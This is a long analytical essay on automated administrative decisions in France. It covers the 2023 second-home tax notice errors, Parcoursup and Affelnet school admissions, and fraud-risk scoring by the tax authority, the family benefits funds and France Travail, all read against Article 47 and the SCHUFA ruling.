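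Taxpayers who accept that the amount is right but cannot pay it may ask the DGFiP to cancel part or all of it. The tax code allows this in cases of hardship and leaves the choice to the administration. The family that lost its furniture in the fire can therefore take its case to a person with real discretion. Parliament has in effect separated calculating the amount from considering hardship, which seems to me a better design than the imaginary town's automated hardship grant, where the program would have had to do both.

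### The second-home tax notices of 2023

A decision computed from fixed rules can still be wrong if the facts are wrong. France used to charge a housing tax, the *taxe d'habitation*, on practically everyone who occupied a home, and nearly 30 million notices were issued in 2017. Parliament abolished it for main homes from 2023 but kept it for second homes. The remaining rule was simple, but the tax administration (DGFiP) now had to know which dwellings were second homes, out of some 71 million premises (*Précisions de la Direction générale des Finances publiques*, 2025).

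Officials previously updated that information by hand. In 2023 the DGFiP asked every owner to declare who occupied each property on 1 January, through an online service called "Gérer mes biens immobiliers" (manage my property).

The results were poor. The Connexion's *A million people in France received tax refunds after issues* reports state auditors' findings that more than a million taxpayers received refunds totalling over €1.3 billion, covering the second-home tax and the tax on vacant dwellings. The finance committee of the Assemblée nationale put the cancelled tax for 2023 at €1.4 billion. For the second-home tax alone, the government told the deputy Pantel in *Risques de fraudes sur le service « Gérer mes biens immobiliers »* that more than €1.05 billion had been cancelled for 2023, and nearly €600 million for 2024 by mid-March 2025. In *Erreurs dans les avis de taxes d'habitations*,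 the deputy Tabarot raised reports that 16,500 minors living with their parents or in student housing had received second-home tax notices.

The main cause was incomplete data. In the reply accompanying *Gérer mes biens immobiliers* (2025) by the Cour des comptes, which audits public spending, the minister accepted that small owners had made no declaration for nearly 20% of their premises. Many people had not understood the new duty to declare, since they had just heard that the government was abolishing the tax. Some tenants had also failed to report a change of address on their income tax returns. The DGFiP had data on only 75% of premises when it drew up the tax rolls, and it sent many notices to people who turned out to owe nothing.

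The DGFiP warned the minister in June 2023, and again on 28 September before the notices went out, that missing declarations could affect the quality of the tax. Over the summer it had considered postponing the tax or reusing the 2022 data, but rejected both as too risky. By the autumn it was technically impossible to correct the problem, because changes to the tax systems require a long cycle of design, development and testing.

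The minister saw no serious alternative to going ahead, since local authorities needed the revenue. That is a fair reason for taxing the second homes the DGFiP knew about, but a poor one for sending demands to people about whom it had no reliable information. The system had no way to hold back doubtful files until someone had checked with the occupant, and nobody could add one once the season had started. With income tax, by contrast, a household that files no return gets no notice in the summer, and the DGFiP has to pursue it separately.

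The newer system compares less badly with the older, more manual one than the headlines suggest. The DGFiP points out that it cancelled €3.7 billion of housing tax in 2017, or 16% of the total. For 2024, the government's figures put cancellations at about 15% of the nearly €4 billion charged on second homes, although people could still make claims when it produced them. For 2023, the share was at least a quarter, if the total charged was no higher than in 2024. Not every cancellation corrects an error, so these percentages are only a rough guide to error rates. They suggest that 2023 was much worse than usual, but that the usual error rate was already fairly high.

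Other errors meant that some people who owed the tax had not paid it, and the DGFiP later issued more than 120,000 supplementary assessments for 2023, worth nearly €155 million. The State paid for the wrong notices, while local authorities kept the money their residents had not owed. This protected local budgets, but it also meant that local authorities lost nothing when a notice was wrong.

The minister said the project and the abolition of the tax on main homes had together allowed the DGFiP to cut 2,600 jobs permanently. In a question in the Assemblée nationale, a deputy cited the auditors' estimate that the new service had cost €56.4 million, including €19.2 million of emergency measures, compared with a first budget of €12.7 million. The minister attributed most of the increase in the project's own cost to a wider scope, to parts whose cost the DGFiP had been unable to estimate at the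 start, and to a stopgap in 2023 that left the tax itself running on the old computer system.

Parliament has since required anyone who rents a second home to say so on the income tax return from 2025, and owners to give the reason when a dwelling is vacant. In the 2024 campaign, small owners had still made no declaration for about 12% of their premises, and large owners for more than 20%.

Under the Senate committee's test, "second home" is a legal classification, and in 2023 the system had to infer it from incomplete or outdated records. Taxpayers got refunds if they noticed the mistake and complained, or if the DGFiP found it. The number of others who paid tax they did not owe is unknown.

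### Union dues and disability cards

Income tax is the usual example for explaining Article 47, but it is hard to reconcile with one of the article's conditions. A fully automated decision must not rely on processing that includes sensitive data, and French tax returns contain some.

A union member can claim a tax credit of 66% of the dues paid, but has to enter the amount on the return, which reveals the membership. A person with a disability card can claim an extra half-share, which cuts the tax of a single person on €30,000 from €2,104 to €1,116. The GDPR's preamble lists disability as health data. Gifts to a church or a political party also earn a tax reduction, and the receipts, at least, can reveal a good deal about the donor. If the courts follow the broad reading of sensitive data that the Défenseur des droits mentions, a joint return by two men or two women may also count as sensitive,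 since it reveals their sexual orientation.

The program uses the disability card to work out the tax, so it is hard to argue that the processing does not concern the card. The wording of Article 47 has no exception for data that people supply themselves to lower their tax. The 2004 exception for decisions that granted a person's request would have covered many of these cases, but Parliament dropped it in 2018. Taken literally, the article would require an official to assess every return that claims union dues or a disability half-share before the notice goes out.

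Neither Article 47 nor the 2018 ruling addresses this point, and several answers are possible. The most natural relies on what Parliament intended. In a 2017 study, the government proposed the exclusion and held up income tax as its model, so it would be odd if the exclusion covered income tax. But the government also meant the exclusion to be total, which makes it harder to read an unstated exception into the text.

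One technical solution would be to keep the sensitive fact away from the program that sets the tax. Several situations give a single person an extra half-share, including disability, veteran status and having raised a child alone. At modest incomes the calculation needs only the number of shares, so a separate step could first convert the boxes on the tax return into that number. At higher incomes it also needs the reason, because the saving from having raised a child alone is capped at €1,079, while disabled people and veterans who reach the ordinary cap of €1,807 get a further reduction of up to €1,801. Even where the number is enough, a separate step without a person in it would still be automated processing of sensitive data, and a court would probably look at the whole chain. Consent does not help much either, because the GDPR's preamble discourages relying on consent given to a public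 authority. The person is rarely in a position to refuse, and here refusing would cost them nearly €1,000.

The question may never reach a judge, because the sensitive data almost always lower the tax bill and the people concerned have no reason to complain. If someone did complain, an official would have to arrive at the same amount, and French courts usually disregard objections to how an authority reached a decision when the law left it no choice about the result.

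Still, the answer matters outside tax. Suppose the courts accept that the DGFiP may process a disability card automatically because it only triggers a fixed reduction. A département could then ask why it may not automate a disability benefit, for which claimants also supply their own data and want a favourable answer. A reasonable distinction is that the card records a yes or no that somebody has already examined, while the benefit depends on an assessment of what the person can do. Article 47 does not draw that distinction, because it applies according to the kind of data, regardless of how much judgment the data require. Parliament could add it in a sentence, and the GDPR's exception for substantial public interest would allow it.

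## School and university admissions: Parcoursup and Affelnet

Until 2017, French school-leavers applied to university through the national website Admission Post-Bac (APB), and for many degrees a program alone determined who got a place. The site began in 2003 and covered the whole country from 2009, according to AFP's *APB définitivement enterrée, son successeur reste à inventer* (2017). An official report, *Admission Post-Bac* (2017), put the number of candidates at nearly 850,000.

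### Admission Post-Bac and the formal notice

Selective courses, such as the preparatory classes for the *grandes écoles*, chose their own students, and APB only passed on their lists. Ordinary university degrees were in principle open to everyone who had passed the *baccalauréat*, the school-leaving examination, so universities could not pick the best candidates. When a popular degree had more applicants than places, the education code allowed candidates to be sorted by home, family situation and preferences.

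APB used these criteria to rank candidates, first by their *académie* (the regional education district), then by how high they had placed the course on their list of wishes, then by family situation. A random number broke any remaining ties. A second program made the offers in three rounds, and the universities had no say in the result.

The education news site Café pédagogique considered this the whole point of APB, because it kept human arrangements out of assignments. The drawback was that a candidate's mathematics marks did not count in an application for a mathematics degree.

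After a complaint in November 2016, the data protection authority (CNIL) inspected the engineering institute in Toulouse that ran the site. The CNIL's *Décision n° MED-2017-053 du 30 août 2017* (2017) then put the higher education ministry on formal notice. Candidates whom the program ranked too low had no other way into the course, so the CNIL concluded that the program alone had taken a decision with legal effects. Candidates who complained received a letter about the number of applications and the three criteria, which did not mention an algorithm, and nobody at the ministry looked at their cases again.

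The CNIL gave the ministry three months to stop making decisions this way. In particular, it asked for human intervention that could take candidates' views into account, which is less demanding than having a person read every application. An official with the power to answer complaints might have been enough, which is close to what Parliament accepted for most administrative decisions in June 2018.

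A human appeal would not have made the random draw lawful. In December 2017 the Conseil d'État annulled the ministry's circular on APB admissions. It held that the criteria in the code were exhaustive, so a draw could be used only exceptionally, to decide between a limited number of candidates. The same limit would have applied to a draw conducted by an official. The minister responded to the CNIL's notice by promising to end the draw, although the CNIL had objected to the lack of human involvement.

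### How Parcoursup divides the work

Parcoursup replaced APB in 2018. In an amendment published by the Assemblée nationale that spring, the government explained that it had designed the new law to impose human intervention in the handling of files, as a consequence of the notice. The work now passes back and forth between people and programs:

1. Candidates enter their wishes on the national platform, in principle up to ten, without putting them in order.
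2. Each institution sets up a committee for its courses. The committee fixes the detailed criteria, ranks the candidates, often with a program's help, and proposes the answers to the head of the institution, who decides.
3. The national program turns each ranking into a calling order and sends out offers.
4. Candidates accept or decline, and the program offers the places they give up to the next people in line.

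Parcoursup candidates do not rank their wishes, so the program cannot assign every place in one round. Pupils who got at least one offer in 2026 received between five and six on average, according to Clubic's *Beaucoup pestent contre Parcoursup dans la rue* (2026). A strong candidate therefore holds up several places until he or she answers. Selective courses can refuse candidates, but ordinary degrees can only accept them or put them on a waiting list. Candidates who feel refused by a crowded law faculty were often just too low on its waiting list to receive an offer.

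The calling order can differ from the committee's ranking. The *recteur*, who heads the académie, sets a minimum share of scholarship holders and, for some courses, a maximum share of candidates from outside the area. The program moves candidates up or down to meet these limits. The ministries estimate that the scholarship shares changed the outcome for nearly 19,400 pupils in 2026, Clubic reports.

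The Conseil constitutionnel's *Commentaire Décision n° 2020-834 QPC du 3 avril 2020* (2020) describes this national stage as not entirely automated because candidates can ask the recteur to reconsider their case on grounds of illness, disability or family responsibilities, or because they have no offer. That description is generous, since the recteur steps in after the program has run, and only for some people. It probably does little harm, because the committees have already judged the candidates, and the program only applies their rankings, the recteur's shares and the candidates' own answers. Whether a person really decides therefore depends on what happens in the committees.

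### The committee and its spreadsheet

The higher education ministry offers institutions a decision-support tool, a spreadsheet with a row for each candidate. Some columns contain marks, and the committee chooses how much each one counts. Others come from a form that the candidate's teachers fill in. In another column, the committee must enter its own mark after examining the file. The committee can also raise a mark by hand if it leaves a short comment explaining why. Half of all courses used the tool in 2019.

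These details come from Parcoursup's ethics and scientific committee, which the Conseil constitutionnel quotes at length. In January 2020 the committee objected to the expression "local algorithms", arguing that juries had always sorted candidates in spreadsheets and that the law required them to examine every file individually. A month later, however, the Cour des comptes found that admissions committees worked in an increasingly automated way, and that the expectations they published did not always match the settings they finally used.

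Both accounts can be true. The compulsory column ensures that every row contains a number, but a committee could enter the same number in thousands of rows.

### Decision 2020-834 QPC

The students' union UNEF wanted to see the programs that universities used to rank candidates. The universities of La Réunion and Corsica refused, as the 2018 admissions law allowed. To protect the secrecy of the committees' deliberations, the law gave access only to candidates, only on request and only after the decision. UNEF challenged this rule through a *question prioritaire de constitutionnalité* (QPC), a constitutional challenge to a statute already in force.

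On 3 April 2020, the Conseil constitutionnel recognised a constitutional right of access to administrative documents. It based this right on Article 15 of the 1789 Declaration, which allows society to ask every public official to account for his administration. It then asked whether the secrecy restricted that right too much.

The judges treated the human decision as one of the safeguards that made the secrecy acceptable. In paragraph 14, they note that institutions are free not to use an algorithm, and that if they do, the committee and then the head of the institution must still assess the merits of each application. This duty had a basis in existing law, which required universities with too many applicants to consider how well a candidate's plans, training and skills fitted the course, and referred to the deliberations of teaching teams.

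They also made the secrecy conditional on every institution publishing, once the national procedure is over, the criteria it applied and the extent to which it used algorithms.

In this reasoning, the committee's work protects candidates from a mechanical ranking and also justifies telling them less about the ranking. If the committee does not really assess the files, candidates are ranked mechanically and still told less. The ministries reasoned similarly in a 2021 note, which the Défenseur des droits cites. They wrote that because the decision was not fully automated, institutions did not have to explain the algorithm's logic to candidates, as the GDPR would otherwise require.

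### Fourteen thousand law applications

In 2018, the law degree at the university of Paris I received 14,777 applications, the one at Paris II 13,084 and the one at Paris Descartes 9,841. The Défenseur des droits takes these figures from the legal scholar Anne Debet, who doubts that committees can examine so many files. The committees have about a month between receiving the files and returning their decisions.

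If ten people at Paris I each spent 140 hours only reviewing files, they would have 5 minutes and 41 seconds per file. In that time, a reader would have to read the marks, the teachers' form and the candidate's letter, then compare the file with thousands that other people had read. Spending a quarter of an hour on each file would take 27 people the whole month, and few law faculties could spare that many in the middle of a teaching year.

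In 2019, Senator Jacques Grosperrin described to a Senate committee how Paris Descartes had selected applicants for one course. A computer program first ranked them. The admissions committee then looked at all the files from the local area, about 600, and the first 100 from elsewhere. The Défenseur des droits does not name the course. If it was the law degree, the committee opened about 7% of the files, and the program's ranking was the only assessment for everyone else.

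The Conseil constitutionnel referred to the decision on *each* application, which leaves little room for reading only the top-ranked files. There is a sensible case for the practice, since a person's attention is most useful near the line between an early offer and a hopeless place on the waiting list, and reading 700 files carefully may do more good than glancing at nearly ten thousand. But the program determines which candidates are near that line. A candidate whose marks collapsed during a long illness may be ranked several thousand places below it, and only somebody who read the file would know why.

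The Défenseur des droits has become more sceptical over time. In January 2019 it found no fully automated processing in Parcoursup, only incomplete information for candidates, according to AEF's *Le secret des délibérations du jury ne doit pas s'opposer à l'information* (2019). In 2024 it described a wide gap between the law and practice, but did not blame the committee members, whose task it called partly impossible.

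### The formula at Sciences Po Bordeaux

The people who choose the weights in the spreadsheet can affect far more candidates than a reader who has six minutes per file. Most institutions use the ministry's tool, but Sciences Po Bordeaux, a selective school of political science, wrote its own formula. The school may use only the personal data that the regulations allow, though it can decide how to use them.

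The ministry's tool works from a pupil's marks, while the Bordeaux formula relies partly on the gap between those marks and the class average. A pupil with 17 out of 20 in a class that averages 16 is two points ahead of a pupil with 15 in a class that averages 11 on marks alone, but three points behind on the gap. The formula therefore disadvantages pupils from schools that mark generously or that admit only strong pupils, whose marks bunch together. It also favours scholarship holders beyond the legal quota, and pupils from schools in the *cordées de la réussite*, partnerships that help pupils from poorer backgrounds into higher education.

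The school compared the candidates who were admissible under each method in 2023.

| Share of admissible candidates | School's own formula | Ministry's tool |
|---|---|---|
| Pupils from a *cordée de la réussite* | 19% | 3% |
| Scholarship holders | 12% | 5% |
| Pupils from overseas France | 8.5% | 3.5% |

The new formula, applied to the same candidates and files, multiplied the share of pupils from the partnerships by six. Vincent Tiberj, the professor who designed the formula, openly calls it a sociological choice, meant to favour schools that accept a mix of pupils in their classes.

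The figures are not enough to determine which method is fairer or which group of students would do better in the course. But the ministry's tool is no more neutral than the Bordeaux formula, because counting marks at face value rewards schools that mark generously. A committee that counts them this way is making a choice, even if it never discusses it. Publishing the criteria, as the Conseil constitutionnel ordered, is therefore as important here as reading the files.

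### Affelnet

Affelnet is the program that assigns pupils to upper secondary schools, or *lycées*, at about age fifteen. It processes hundreds of thousands of pupils every year. Families list the schools they want, and the program gives each wish points for such things as the pupil's marks. Where a school has too few places, the pupils with the most points get in.

Each académie sets its own priorities, and Paris changed them in 2021. Under the old rules, marks and scholarship status decided most assignments within four large districts. 20 Minutes' *Réforme d'Affelnet* (2021) quotes the recteur, Christophe Kerrero, on the result: 95% of new pupils at the lycée Charlemagne had an average of 15 out of 20, compared with 3% at the lycée Henri-Bergson. The new rules gave pupils priority at five schools within 25 minutes of home and gave extra points to scholarship holders and pupils from disadvantaged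 lower secondary schools.

The effects showed within a few months. 20 Minutes' *Satisfaction des familles, mixité sociale… Quel est le bilan d'Affelnet ?* (2021) reports that 428 Paris pupils had no school after the first round in 2021, down from 668 the year before. Among pupils going into the general stream, 54.9% got their first choice, up from 49% in 2020. The share of scholarship holders rose in the most privileged lycées.

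The first-choice figures need careful reading because families adapt their wishes to the rules. One parents' representative pointed out that a third choice might be an average school nearby. Even so, people rewrote a points scale and thereby changed where a whole year group went, as at Sciences Po Bordeaux.

Under the education code, the academic inspector, a senior official of the education ministry, decides assignments with the help of a committee. Affelnet legally does not make these decisions, and the ministerial order that set it up describes it as a tool to "facilitate the management" of assignments.

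### The pupil with 0.000

In the 2021 campaign, one pupil was refused a place at every school on her list. Her parents, who knew her marks, could not understand why and asked for the information behind the decision. The score sheet listed 0.000 for her school results. The education authority had made a gross error, which it corrected after the parents found it.

After an investigation, the Défenseur des droits concluded in June 2023 that the authority had fully automated the decision. A zero for a whole year's results is so unusual that anybody who looked at the sheet should have checked it. The authority explained that 0.000 could mean that a pupil had been absent or that the school had exempted them from assessment. The Défenseur des droits replied that such a case would also be exceptional, so the authority should have looked for the reason while considering the decision. The authority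 could not produce any record that the committee had been involved or had given an opinion.

The explanation is also weak because, if the same value can stand for an exempted pupil, an absent pupil and a data-entry error, the program treats all three as the worst pupil in the district. An exempted pupil would have lost every place even if no clerk had made a mistake.

The Défenseur des droits inferred from this one case that Affelnet decisions may be fully automated on a massive scale, at least for some pupils. The report gives no figure, and a single case is weak evidence of how many decisions are affected. It is better evidence about the procedure, since a committee examining assignments as the code intends should have quickly noticed a pupil with good marks and a zero on her sheet.

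An assignment classed as fully automated must meet the conditions of Article 47, and it is void if it does not mention the algorithm.

Having a person read every file is a slow way to catch an error like this. The Paris académie made 24,296 assignments between June and September 2024, and checking them at five minutes each would take more than 2,000 hours, or a month's work for about 15 people. A program could hold back every file with a zero in the results column and send only those to an official, which might take an afternoon. This pupil's refusals and the 2023 notices for the tax on second homes all went out without a check of this kind for doubtful files.

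Her parents asked about the result only because it was absurd. With a smaller error, she might have lost only her first choice, and nobody would have noticed.

### The Paris map of 2025

Parents have since challenged the rules of Affelnet as well as its results. In April 2025 the Paris académie issued a circular for that year's assignments, with a link to an interactive map of the priority areas. The map changed the priority areas for some schools. Pupils at the *collège* (lower secondary school) Victor Hugo, for example, lost their priority for the lycée Charlemagne and gained it for the lycée Fénelon.

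The Tribunal administratif de Paris' *Ordonnance du 7 mai 2025* (2025) suspended the circular while families were already entering their school choices. The académie must define the areas on the map jointly with the regional council, and the map contradicted the académie's own order of May 2024. The previous year's circular temporarily came back into force.

The parents also argued that the académie had not published the algorithm's rules, that it gave a 500-point bonus at its own discretion, and that it had no rule for separating pupils with equal points. The académie replied that no text required it to describe the tie-break in the circular, and that it would send out an addendum. The judge already had sufficient grounds for suspension and did not rule on these points, so it remains open how much about Affelnet the académie has to publish.

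The judge examined whether the people who drew the new map had the power to do so. Affelnet would have applied the old map or the new one with equal accuracy. In a question published by the Assemblée nationale (2025) the same year, a deputy called for real openness about the algorithm and a review of the bonus points. In 2026 the academic director still formally issued each assignment based on Affelnet's results, according to the tutoring company digiSchool's *Pas d’affectation au lycée après la 3e* (2026).

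### The end of Parcoursup

Parcoursup handled a record 1,046,000 candidates in 2026. Of the pupils who had applied, 91.5% received at least one offer. Clubic calculates that about 56,000 received none, while just over 32,000 candidates turned to the regional commissions that look for remaining places case by case. In the autumn, pupils blocked schools across the country, partly in protest against the platform. On 26 October the government gave way and announced that it would replace Parcoursup. Linternaute's *Mouvement lycéen* reports that student and school unions called the wider package insufficient.

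According to Lautier's *Parcoursup supprimé en 2028 et remplacé par une plateforme à l'IA*, the last Parcoursup session will be in 2027 and the new platform will open in 2028. Lautier also writes that institutions must explain every refusal and publish their selection criteria with the weights from June 2027. SocialMag's *« Remplacement » de Parcoursup, classes de 28 élèves et rénovations* (2026) puts the duty to explain refusals in 2026, but that year's session had closed in September, so Lautier's date is more plausible.

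The Défenseur des droits asked as early as 2019 for the weights to be made public, which would make it easier to check what the committees contribute. If the marks and weights reproduce a ranking exactly, the committee has added nothing to it. Explaining refusals will be harder. At one minute each, 14,777 explanations would take 246 hours, so a large law faculty will probably use a program to write them too.

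The government also wants to remove the name of the candidate's school from the file, so that it no longer counts against anybody. But Sciences Po Bordeaux gives extra weight to pupils from partner schools, and it could not do so without knowing the school, unless the new platform separately indicated which candidates come from partner schools.

The new platform will centre on a guidance tool that uses artificial intelligence and the results of earlier campaigns to suggest courses that suit a pupil's record and wishes. A committee of pupils, teachers and ministry officials was due to report on the platform's design at the end of November. Lautier warns that a model trained on past campaigns will learn their sorting and biases, and notes that nobody has explained how to prevent this.

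Article 47 would not obviously apply to such a tool, because advice is not an administrative decision. The tool could still affect admissions considerably. If it steers a pupil away from a law degree, the pupil may never apply, so no committee would read the file and there would be no refusal to explain or appeal.

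## Fraud scores: when a machine chooses whom to check

A fraud score can affect people without anyone taking a decision about them, just as a guidance tool can change a pupil's life by steering them away from a law degree. The score estimates how likely a file is to contain an error or fraud, and a high score can trigger a check. Authorities tend to describe the score as mere preparation because an official examines the file before the authority reclaims any money. But the person selected already has to find old payslips and answer questions about who lives in their home, and sometimes an inspector visits.

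Most automated checks involve no score. The French family benefits funds made 29.2 million checks in 2025, according to 1001web's *Fraude CAF 2025*, and 27.5 million of them were automatic comparisons with the records of other bodies, such as the tax authority. If a claimant declares €900 a month and the employer reported €1,200, the claimant's own file contains a contradiction. A risk score instead compares the claimant with people whose files contained mistakes in the past. Claimants can score high even if they declared everything correctly, and they then have no mistake to correct.

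A witness at a hearing of the Assemblée nationale made a similar distinction between programs. The administration has used some for sixty years to calculate taxes and benefits, while those that predict a situation from past cases, such as the family benefits score, are more controversial.

### Tax: data mining and web collection

The tax authority (DGFiP) has used data mining since 2014 to choose whom to audit, first among businesses and later individuals as well. The program searches returns and third-party data for files that resemble past cases of evasion and passes them to the audit teams. An official opens the file and decides whether to go further. The DGFiP does not publish the detailed criteria, since a tax evader who knew them could avoid meeting them.

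At the end of 2019, Parliament also gave the tax and customs authorities access to data from social networks and online platforms. Article 154 of the budget law for 2020 let them use programs, for a three-year trial, to collect and analyse what people had made public there. The aim was to detect fraud such as undeclared trading, or claiming to live abroad while living in France.

The Conseil constitutionnel ruled on the article in December 2019. It had to balance the fight against tax evasion with private life and freedom of expression. The background file for the ruling, *Décision n° 2019-796 DC, Loi de finances pour 2020, Dossier documentaire* (Conseil constitutionnel, 2020), traces the fight against tax evasion to Article 13 of the 1789 Declaration, which requires citizens to share the cost of public administration according to their means. The file also lists the June 2018 ruling on administrative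 algorithms among the precedents.

The judges upheld most of the article because of its safeguards. One is that the authorities cannot start criminal, tax or customs proceedings without assessing the person's situation individually, and they cannot base that assessment only on the program's results. The judges struck out the use of web collection against people who had ignored a formal notice to file a return, because the administration already knew of that breach without reading anyone's posts.

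A tax notice may therefore go out with no official involved, but an official must be involved in proceedings that begin with a photograph on a social network. This difference makes sense because the tax is calculated by applying a fixed scale to declared figures, whereas somebody has to interpret the photograph. For example, a man pictured on a yacht may not own it.

The safeguard applies when proceedings start, after the program has collected the data and picked out the person. An official satisfies it by properly examining one file, even if the program alone chose that file from millions. The ruling does not settle whether the program's choice is itself a decision.

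### The family benefits score

The Caisse nationale des allocations familiales (Cnaf) heads the local funds that pay family benefits, housing aid and the *revenu de solidarité active* (RSA), a minimum income. *Algorithme discriminatoire de notation de la CNAF* (2026), by the lawyers' union Syndicat des avocats de France, reports that Cnaf's scoring covers 32 million people and produces more than 13 million scores every month.

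The Cnaf uses a statistical program that works out, from files officials have already checked, how much each characteristic raises or lowers the odds of an overpayment. These effects multiply. Suppose 10 in 100 households of some ordinary type have an overpayment, which gives odds of 10 to 90. If unemployment doubles the odds, an otherwise identical household with an unemployed member has about an 18% chance of an overpayment. If a further characteristic multiplies the odds by 1.5, the chance rises to 25%. (These multipliers are invented; the real ones are in the model's code.) The funds use the scores to choose which households to visit or ask for documents.

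A new version of the model came into use in January 2026. 1001web reports that it flags files with a probable overpayment of more than €600 over six months, whether or not the claimant meant to deceive. It does not flag underpayments, so it does not help households that the fund has underpaid.

The lawyers' union says that the factors that raise a score include low income, unemployment, and receiving the RSA or the disability allowance for adults. Deputies, in a text published by the Assemblée nationale, listed low income, single motherhood, living in a poor neighbourhood and birth outside France. Their list is weaker evidence because they wrote while the code was still secret and relied on the little that had come out.

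The results are better documented than the causes. Clubic's *France Travail veut utiliser l’IA pour profiler des millions de demandeurs d’emploi* gives the Cnaf's own statistics for 2024, when the previous model was in use. The last column below is calculated from the other two.

| Households | Share of claimants | Share of data-mining checks | Chance of selection compared with all other households |
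|---|---|---|---|
| Receiving the RSA | 13% | 51% | 7 times |
| Single-parent | 16% | 49% | 5 times |
| Head of household unemployed | 10% | 22% | 2.5 times |

The groups overlap, so the multiples do not add up. A single mother on the RSA belongs to two of them.

The table alone cannot show whether this amounts to discrimination. The RSA depends on income that claimants must declare repeatedly, and any benefit with rules like that produces more errors than a flat payment per child. A fund that looked for errors where they are most common would check RSA households more often even if its staff chose files by hand. A more useful comparison is how often the checks find overpayments. If they found them less often in RSA households than in others, the funds would be checking RSA households too much by their own standard. If the rates were similar, the selection would be accurate, and the remaining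 question would be whether the State should concentrate its suspicion on its poorest residents at all.

The funds reply that a score proves nothing and that an official decides after examining the file. They can also point to an ethics committee of lawyers, philosophers and technology specialists, and to the source code of the new model, which they published in January 2026. The committee's minutes from October 2025 record an agreement that later minutes should show where members disagreed (Cnaf, 2025). Publishing the code is the most useful of these steps, because outsiders can run invented households through it and see who scores high. But it came late, and La Quadrature du Net, a French digital rights association, notes that the Cnaf was defending the secrecy of its code in court around the time it published the new version.

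On 15 October 2024, fifteen organisations applied to the Conseil d'État to challenge the Cnaf's refusal to withdraw the score. *Application instituting proceedings* (Fitzjean Ó Cobhthaigh, 2024) lists La Quadrature du Net first among the applicants. La Quadrature du Net explains in its reply brief that the refusal was silent, as the director had not answered the organisations' request by 16 September. They rely on data protection law and the ban on discrimination.

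Ten more organisations joined the case in January 2026, including the trade union confederation CGT and the European network EDRi. According to La Quadrature du Net's *CNAF's discriminatory scoring algorithm* (2026), the written phase was expected to close that month, with a hearing in the spring. There appears to have been no ruling by early December.

The change of model complicates the case. La Quadrature du Net (2026) told the court in February that it had asked for the variables of the older model, which was in use when the Cnaf refused the claimants' request, and had received no reply. The claimants could therefore read only the successor to the model they were challenging. This may matter less than it seems, because since 2019 the Conseil d'État has judged a refusal to repeal a regulation by the circumstances on the day of its own ruling. If it applies that approach to the score, it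 will examine the model now in use, whose code is public. The claimants also want it to refer questions to the Court of Justice of the European Union, which would add many months to the case.

### The tool tested at France Travail

France Travail, the public employment agency, checks whether jobseekers are looking for work and can cut their benefits if they are not. According to KultureGeek, a French technology news site, the agency made 200,000 such checks in 2017 and 730,000 in 2025, and the government's target for 2027 is 1.5 million.

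In December 2025 France Travail showed its ethics committee a tool for choosing whom to check. La Quadrature du Net and Radio France made the agency's document public in July 2026 (*France Travail déploie un outil de profilage algorithmique*, 2026). The tool is a decision tree, a learning method that sorts files through a series of questions, such as whether the person's CV is online or whether they have missed an appointment. France Travail trained it on 60,000 earlier checks, and the program selected questions that group files with similar outcomes. New files that land in a suspicious group go on a priority list.

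The score uses 26 variables, including the work a person has declared, self-employment, level of education, time since registration, recent interviews, earlier failings such as missed appointments, and whether the person is looking for a job in an occupation short of staff. KultureGeek also lists the age of the CV, postponed appointments and refused job offers.

Several of these have innocent explanations. Clubic points out that someone may have no CV online because they struggle with computers, or few interviews because France Travail has supported them badly. In the second case, the agency's failings would count against the jobseeker.

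The agency tried the tool in two campaigns of about 7,000 files each. All the people concerned had left their job through a *rupture conventionnelle*, a termination agreed with the employer that entitles the worker to unemployment benefit.

KultureGeek reports a "taux de contrôle" (check rate) of 50.4% with the algorithm and 33.2% without it, but does not define the term. The rate is probably the share of selected files that an official, after a first look, sent on for an in-depth check. KultureGeek also reports that the tool identified 79% of the cases that led to an in-depth check, so France Travail was evidently measuring that step. The rate can hardly be the share of all jobseekers who are checked, which is far lower.

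This reading allows a rough test of the tool, provided that all the figures describe comparable files. Out of 10,000 files, 3,320 would go to an in-depth check without the tool. The tool finds 79% of these, or about 2,620. If they make up 50.4% of the files it flags, it must flag about 5,200 files, just over half the total. Around 15% of the files it leaves out would also have gone to an in-depth check. The tool therefore reduces the number of wasted first looks, but it sorts files only roughly, and nearly half of the people it flags would face no further check after the first look.

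The tool did less well with checks that ended in a sanction or in measures to restart the person's job search. It found 64% of these, while picking half the files at random would have found about half. It seems much better at predicting which files will make an official suspicious than which people have broken the rules, as might be expected of a program trained on officials' past work.

In *Prévenir les abus des ruptures conventionnelles*, the deputy Delphine Lingemann argues that people abuse agreed terminations. As evidence, she cites two campaigns of checks on 15,000 people between July and December 2025, in which only 47% were actively looking for work. France Travail almost certainly tried the tool in these campaigns. If the tool chose some of the people because they looked suspicious, the 47% figure cannot be applied to everyone who leaves a job by agreement.

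The first version of the tool selected too many people on low incomes. France Travail traced this to the reference daily wage, the figure used to calculate unemployment benefit, and removed that variable. According to KultureGeek, a bias linked to level of education has shrunk but remains. Clubic writes that the agency also rebalanced the selection by income. The agency defends its data as objective and quantifiable, and told its ethics committee that AI would remove preconceptions. Its own tests are the best argument against this, because the tool had learned to select poor people too often and staff had to find and remove that bias.

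Removing one variable may not be enough, since education, occupation and time out of work all partly indicate pay. The training data are a deeper problem, because officials always targeted particular groups as well as checking jobseekers at random. If a group has been checked often, more of its members will appear among the files with failings, and the program will tend to select that group for more checks. Training the tool only on randomly selected files would avoid this but would leave a smaller sample.

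La Quadrature du Net has the list of variables but not the decision tree, and expects the agency to refuse its request for the code. The secrecy here is a choice, because a small decision tree fits on a few pages and a layperson can follow it.

### What the SCHUFA ruling adds

The Court of Justice's December 2023 ruling on the German credit agency SCHUFA (case C-634/21) is the claimants' best legal support for treating a score as a decision. The case arose after a bank refused OQ a loan based on a SCHUFA score.

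The Court read "decision" in Article 22 broadly enough to include calculating a probability. The article also requires legal or similarly significant effects, and the German court had found that banks almost always refused a loan when the score was too low. Under the ruling, the test is whether a third party "draws strongly" on the score to grant, refuse or end a contract.

The ruling also closed a gap in the duty to explain scores. If only the bank had taken a decision, SCHUFA would have had no duty to explain its score, and the bank could not explain a score it had not calculated.

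A French fund both calculates the score and makes the later decision, so this exact gap does not arise. The reasoning can still apply, depending on which later decision uses the score.

One candidate is the final finding that a claimant owes money or has failed to look for work, but the case for applying SCHUFA to it is weak. A claimant whose papers are in order keeps the benefit, however high the score, and officials have to establish any overpayment from evidence. France Travail's *Evolutions du contrôle de la recherche d’emploi* (2024) tells advisers to give detailed reasons for negative decisions, and a flag from the program would not be such a reason. The 50.4% figure probably means that officials went no further with about half the files, which also weakens the case.

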